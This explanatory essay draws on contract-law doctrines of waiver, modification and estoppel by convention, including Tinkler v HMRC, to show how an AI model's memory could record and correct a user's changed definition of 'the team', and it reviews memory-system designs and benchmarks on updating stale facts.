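Under section 1-303(f), in the New York State Senate's text, a course of performance is relevant to show "a waiver or modification" of any term that conflicts with it. Suppose a user starts a long task by defining "the team" as all nine members of her department. The assistant sends one part after another to only the three designers and shows her their names, and she accepts this. She may have modified the definition, or merely waived it by letting the departures pass. In doubtful cases the drafters generally preferred to find a waiver.

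Subsection (f) covers only conduct under the present agreement. The eleven sessions were separate jobs, so the user had no continuing term to waive, and she can depart from the old practice in her next request.

Under section 2-209(5), as the Massachusetts Legislature publishes it, a party can also retract a waiver affecting the part of a contract that has yet to be performed. The other side must receive reasonable notice that the party will insist on the original term. The party cannot retract the waiver if doing so would be unjust because the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on it. For example, a buyer who has accepted late deliveries all year can demand punctual ones again, but perhaps not immediately if the supplier relied on the waiver and sold its spare lorry.

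"From now on, all nine" gives an assistant enough notice, because it has made no investment based on the old meaning that it would need time to unwind. The designers, though, may have relied on the old practice. If they wrote candid comments on a draft because only the three of them would read it, sending the next version to six more people would be unfair to them. The assistant can apply the new meaning to new files at once and ask the user about any files that still contain old comments.

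The parties to a contract can also restrict how they may change it. Section 2-209(2) enforces a signed agreement that allows modification only by a signed writing. In the New York State Senate's version, an amendment that took effect in June 2026 adds "or other signed record". But under subsection (4), an attempted modification that doesn't meet this requirement can still operate as a waiver. A user might similarly tell her assistant to change a definition only when she types the change herself. If she then knowingly lets one file go to the wrong people, the assistant should treat that as an exception and leave the definition unchanged.

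### When both sides have acted on a mistake

English law has a separate rule for shared mistakes, called estoppel by convention. According to Harneys' *The English Supreme Court clarifies estoppel by convention* (2021), it can prevent parties who have acted on a common assumption from asserting the true position. A leading recent case, Tinkler v HMRC, began with a stale entry in a database.

In July 2005 HMRC, the British tax authority, tried to open an enquiry into Mr Tinkler's 2003/04 tax return by sending a notice to an address where he no longer lived. Its system had wrongly changed his address back to that one, according to RPC's *Tinkler* (2021). His advisers still answered HMRC's questions that autumn, according to the press summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Tinkler (Respondent) v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs (Appellant)*. HMRC corrected the address on 1 November.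 In 2012 it told him that he owed £701,990.96, and he argued that the enquiry had never validly begun.

The Supreme Court ruled for HMRC in 2021. According to HSF Kramer's *estoppel by convention and notices of enquiry* (2021), the main reason was that Tinkler and his advisers had long corresponded with HMRC as though the enquiry were valid. HMRC had relied on this shared assumption to its detriment by not sending another notice before the time limit expired. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* adds that the two sides' mutual dealings were enough without a contract.

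The court required more than a belief that both sides happened to hold. It approved principles from an earlier tax case, with slight later modifications mentioned in 33 Bedford Row's *Estoppel by Convention (Collatory Case)*. According to New Law Journal's *Estoppel* (2009), the parties must have "expressly shared" the assumption, and the party who would lose by the estoppel must have taken some responsibility for it. A note in an assistant's memory would not meet that test, but a user's reply of "Thanks, that's everyone" to a list of three names might.

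Tinkler concerned an enquiry that had already ended. Whether the estoppel would still apply to new dealings after the parties discovered their mistake is a separate question. In *Hamel-Smith v Pycroft and Jetsave Ltd* (1987), Mr Justice Peter Gibson held that it would not. The published case note lists his statement as approved in *Hiscox v Outhwaite*, which the House of Lords decided in 1991. An article in *The Advocate*, a Canadian legal magazine, calls the statement wrong but acknowledges that many decisions have cited it with approval.

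Under that rule, Tinkler could not undo an enquiry that both sides had treated as valid, but HMRC could not have kept sending new notices to the old address once it knew of the error. The same distinction between past and future applies to an assistant. Once the user explains that she means all nine, the assistant has no basis for continuing with three, however long she let it do so. But if the assistant read her instructions reasonably at the time, her explanation does not turn the earlier sends into breaches.

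### How memory systems record a change

To follow a correction without losing track of the past, a system has to distinguish the current meaning from the old one. Qin and Lu compare designs by whether the system decides which value is current when new information arrives or only when someone asks, and by whether it keeps or erases the value it replaces.

Mem0, a widely used memory program, overwrites old entries as new information arrives. A plain archive keeps every statement and leaves the model to work out which is current. Zep keeps old entries and records the period when each was valid. Qin and Lu's system also keeps old entries, but records why it stopped using each one. It marks a stale value as "superseded" when a newer one has replaced it, and a mistaken value as "contradicted". It can also mark a value as "contested" and keep both candidates until the user settles the matter.

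They tested what happens when an update is itself a mistake. In 140 simulated cases, a false report replaced an object's true location, and a later message retracted the report without repeating the original location. Their system restored the original every time, but a version of it that erased replaced values never did. Zep's approach kept the original value but had no operation for making it current again, so it also failed every time. For the user with the promotion, the equivalent would be "Ignore what I said about all nine, I only meant the plan". An assistant that had overwritten its entry could not recover whom the entry named before.

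Hiding old statements can also make answers less accurate. On questions about facts that had changed, Qin and Lu's system dropped an earlier statement whenever it had recorded a later one as replacing it. Outdated answers fell from 23.6 to 10.9 per cent, but overall accuracy on those questions also fell, from 69.2 to 65.4 per cent. Accuracy fell further, from 29.3 to 15.2 per cent, on questions that required counting, such as how many films a user had watched, because the system took each new film as a replacement for the last. All these tests used a small model, and a larger one might separate the cases better. But the same error could easily affect private meanings. If a user calls two different firms "the client" in two projects, a system might wrongly treat the second firm as a replacement for the first.

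Dates and links to the original conversation help the assistant tell such cases apart. MemMachine stores each message with its time, author and session, and links every indexed sentence to the message it came from. An assistant with such a record could trace the line about the designers to the user's own words or to one of its own reports, and could see that the exchange took place before her promotion.

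Users can correct some entries in the settings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An edit is good evidence of what the user wants, but it may leave the old meaning in past conversations that the assistant can still search. It also may not stop the system from repeating that kind of mistake. Guo and colleagues catalogued 297 memory architectures that handle images, sound or video as well as text, and found that few revise their own rules for writing memories after deployment. A system that has stored a description as a label may therefore do the same with the next phrase.

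### Whether models use the newer information

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, has 500 questions about long simulated chat histories. Its knowledge-update questions test whether an assistant keeps up with changes. The user shares a fact about her life and later reveals that it has changed, and the assistant must answer with the current version. She often reveals facts indirectly, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing that she has bought a car.

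Scores on these questions vary widely. *MemReader* (2026) lists 53 per cent for a system called MIRIX, 67 for Mem0, 74 for Zep and 90 for Memobase. Other systems score higher in their developers' own tests. *MutMem* (2026) reports 67 correct answers out of 72, or 93 per cent, and MemMachine reached 96 per cent in its best configuration. *Eywa* (2026) also reports 96 per cent, but it measured whether the system retrieved enough to answer. The developers used different models and graders, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that good systems now handle most changes of this kind.

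The grading is more lenient than office work would be. *DeferMem* (2026) reprints instructions that count a reply as correct if it gives the updated answer, even if it also includes the old information. "Your team was Ana, Ben and Chloe, and is now all nine" would pass, as it should. But an assistant that has to email the team must choose one of the two lists.

Retrieving the right entry doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a question about how many stars a user needed for a café's gold level. The search ranked the current figure, 120, first and the old one, 125, third, but the model still failed to treat the old figure as obsolete.

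*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem in an experiment. The researchers gave two open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When one statement held the answer and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer. Accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

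The drop may exaggerate the effect of age. Often, the outdated statement was true in the real world and the newer one was invented. For example, one newer statement credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have relied on what they learned in training. With private meanings, the same tendency would lead a model to read a word in its ordinary sense, which might help when a user drops her shorthand but hurt when she has just adopted it.

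A promotion is harder to handle than a new number of stars, because the user may announce it without mentioning "the team". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier fact out of date without contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, a change to one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and the assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes. The promotion is of this second kind, since a new job changes who is on the team.

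The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7 per cent. The table gives Gemini's results for each kind of question, with examples adapted to the user's department.

| What the question does | Example | Same fact changes | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Is my team still just the three designers?" | 92% | 69% |
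| Takes the old fact for granted | "Book a table for the three people on my team" | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | "Send the reorganisation plan to the team" | 71% | 55% |

Gemini could often recognise that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but still rely on it when a request assumed it was true. Memory software did not reliably help. One system, LightMem, found the old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases when new evidence arrived, but flagged only 3.3 per cent of those entries for updating. A prototype by Chao and colleagues, which checks related entries whenever something changes, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent.

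Some of the benchmark's answers are open to argument. In one case, a user last known to live in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model should conclude that the user has moved, though the user could be on holiday. Similarly, a broken leg may interrupt a cycling habit without ending it. In real use, asking "Are you still in Portland?" would often be better than assuming either answer. Developers have also released stronger models since the benchmark appeared in May 2026. Even so, a system that scores over 90 per cent on *LongMemEval* may miss the significance of a promotion.

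An assistant can also discard entries that are still valid. *PACMI* (2026) tests for both errors with 100 cases, each with six memories. Three form a chain in which the second depends on the first and the third on the second, and the other three include a related memory that remains valid. For the user's department, the chain might run from "she manages three designers" to "'the team' means Ana, Ben and Chloe" to "the Friday summary goes to Ana, Ben and Chloe". The promotion casts doubt on all three, but a related memory of Chloe's email address would still be valid.

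### Correcting "the team"

Suppose the user's promotion took effect on 1 October. On 5 October she asks the assistant to send the reorganisation plan to "the team". It sends the plan to the three designers and tells her it left out the other six. How it should correct its memory depends on her reply.

| Her reply | What it suggests | Old entry | Past actions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's all nine of them now" | The entry is stale | Keep it, with an end date of 1 October | Any since 1 October |
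| "I always mean everyone who works for me" | The entry was mistaken | Keep it, marked as wrong | All that relied on it |
| "Send this one to everyone" | This file is an exception | Leave it in force | Only this one |

If she replies only "No, all nine", the assistant can't tell which of these she means. It can send the plan to the other six, then ask whether she wants "the team" to mean all nine in future. If it changed the entry without asking, it might mistakenly record a one-time exception as the new meaning.

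Suppose she writes "It's all nine of them now". The assistant could propose a new entry such as "'The team' means everyone who reports to the user, nine people on 5 October". It should not simply replace the three names with nine, because that list would go stale when someone joined or left. If she accepts the new entry, it contains both the rule and the list, and the assistant can check the list against the staff directory before sending each message.

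The old meaning is still useful for reading old messages. In June the user wrote that "the team" liked the second draft of the website. If the assistant applied the new meaning to that message, it might tell her that nine people had approved a draft six of them had never seen. So the assistant should keep the old entry with its dates and the link to the original sessions, but leave it out of what it retrieves for new requests. Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest that even a clearly superseded entry can mislead a model that sees it beside the current one.

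Next, the assistant should look for anything that depends on the old entry. Suppose it had also stored "The team prefers short briefs". It learned this from three designers and has no evidence about the other six, so it should rewrite the note to name the three. If it had passed their names to another software agent that sends the Friday summary, it has to correct that agent's copy too, because the next reader will rely on the written version, as with Goode's deed.

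Correcting the record does not fix what the assistant has already done. HMRC corrected Tinkler's address in November 2005, but the notice had already gone to the old one. The eleven earlier emails need no follow-up, because the team had only three members when the assistant sent them. That would be true even if the entry had been mistaken from the start, since both readings gave the same recipients. But the assistant should send the plan to the other six.

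An action that still has effects is harder to put right. Suppose that in June the assistant created a shared folder for "the team" and gave the three designers access. The folder is still in use, and under the new meaning the other six would have access too. But it may contain the designers' candid comments or early drafts of the reorganisation plan, which the six could read as soon as they were added. The assistant should leave access unchanged and ask the user whether to add them or start a new folder.

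The repair is larger for the user who had always meant all nine people by "the team". Six of her colleagues missed eleven files, but sending them all eleven at once would not help. The assistant should list the files and let her choose which to send. A new holiday policy is probably worth sending late, while a room change for a meeting in April is not.

If the assistant had instead sent files to people who should not have seen them, it could not take the files back. It should tell the user exactly who received what, so that she can decide whether to speak to the recipients.
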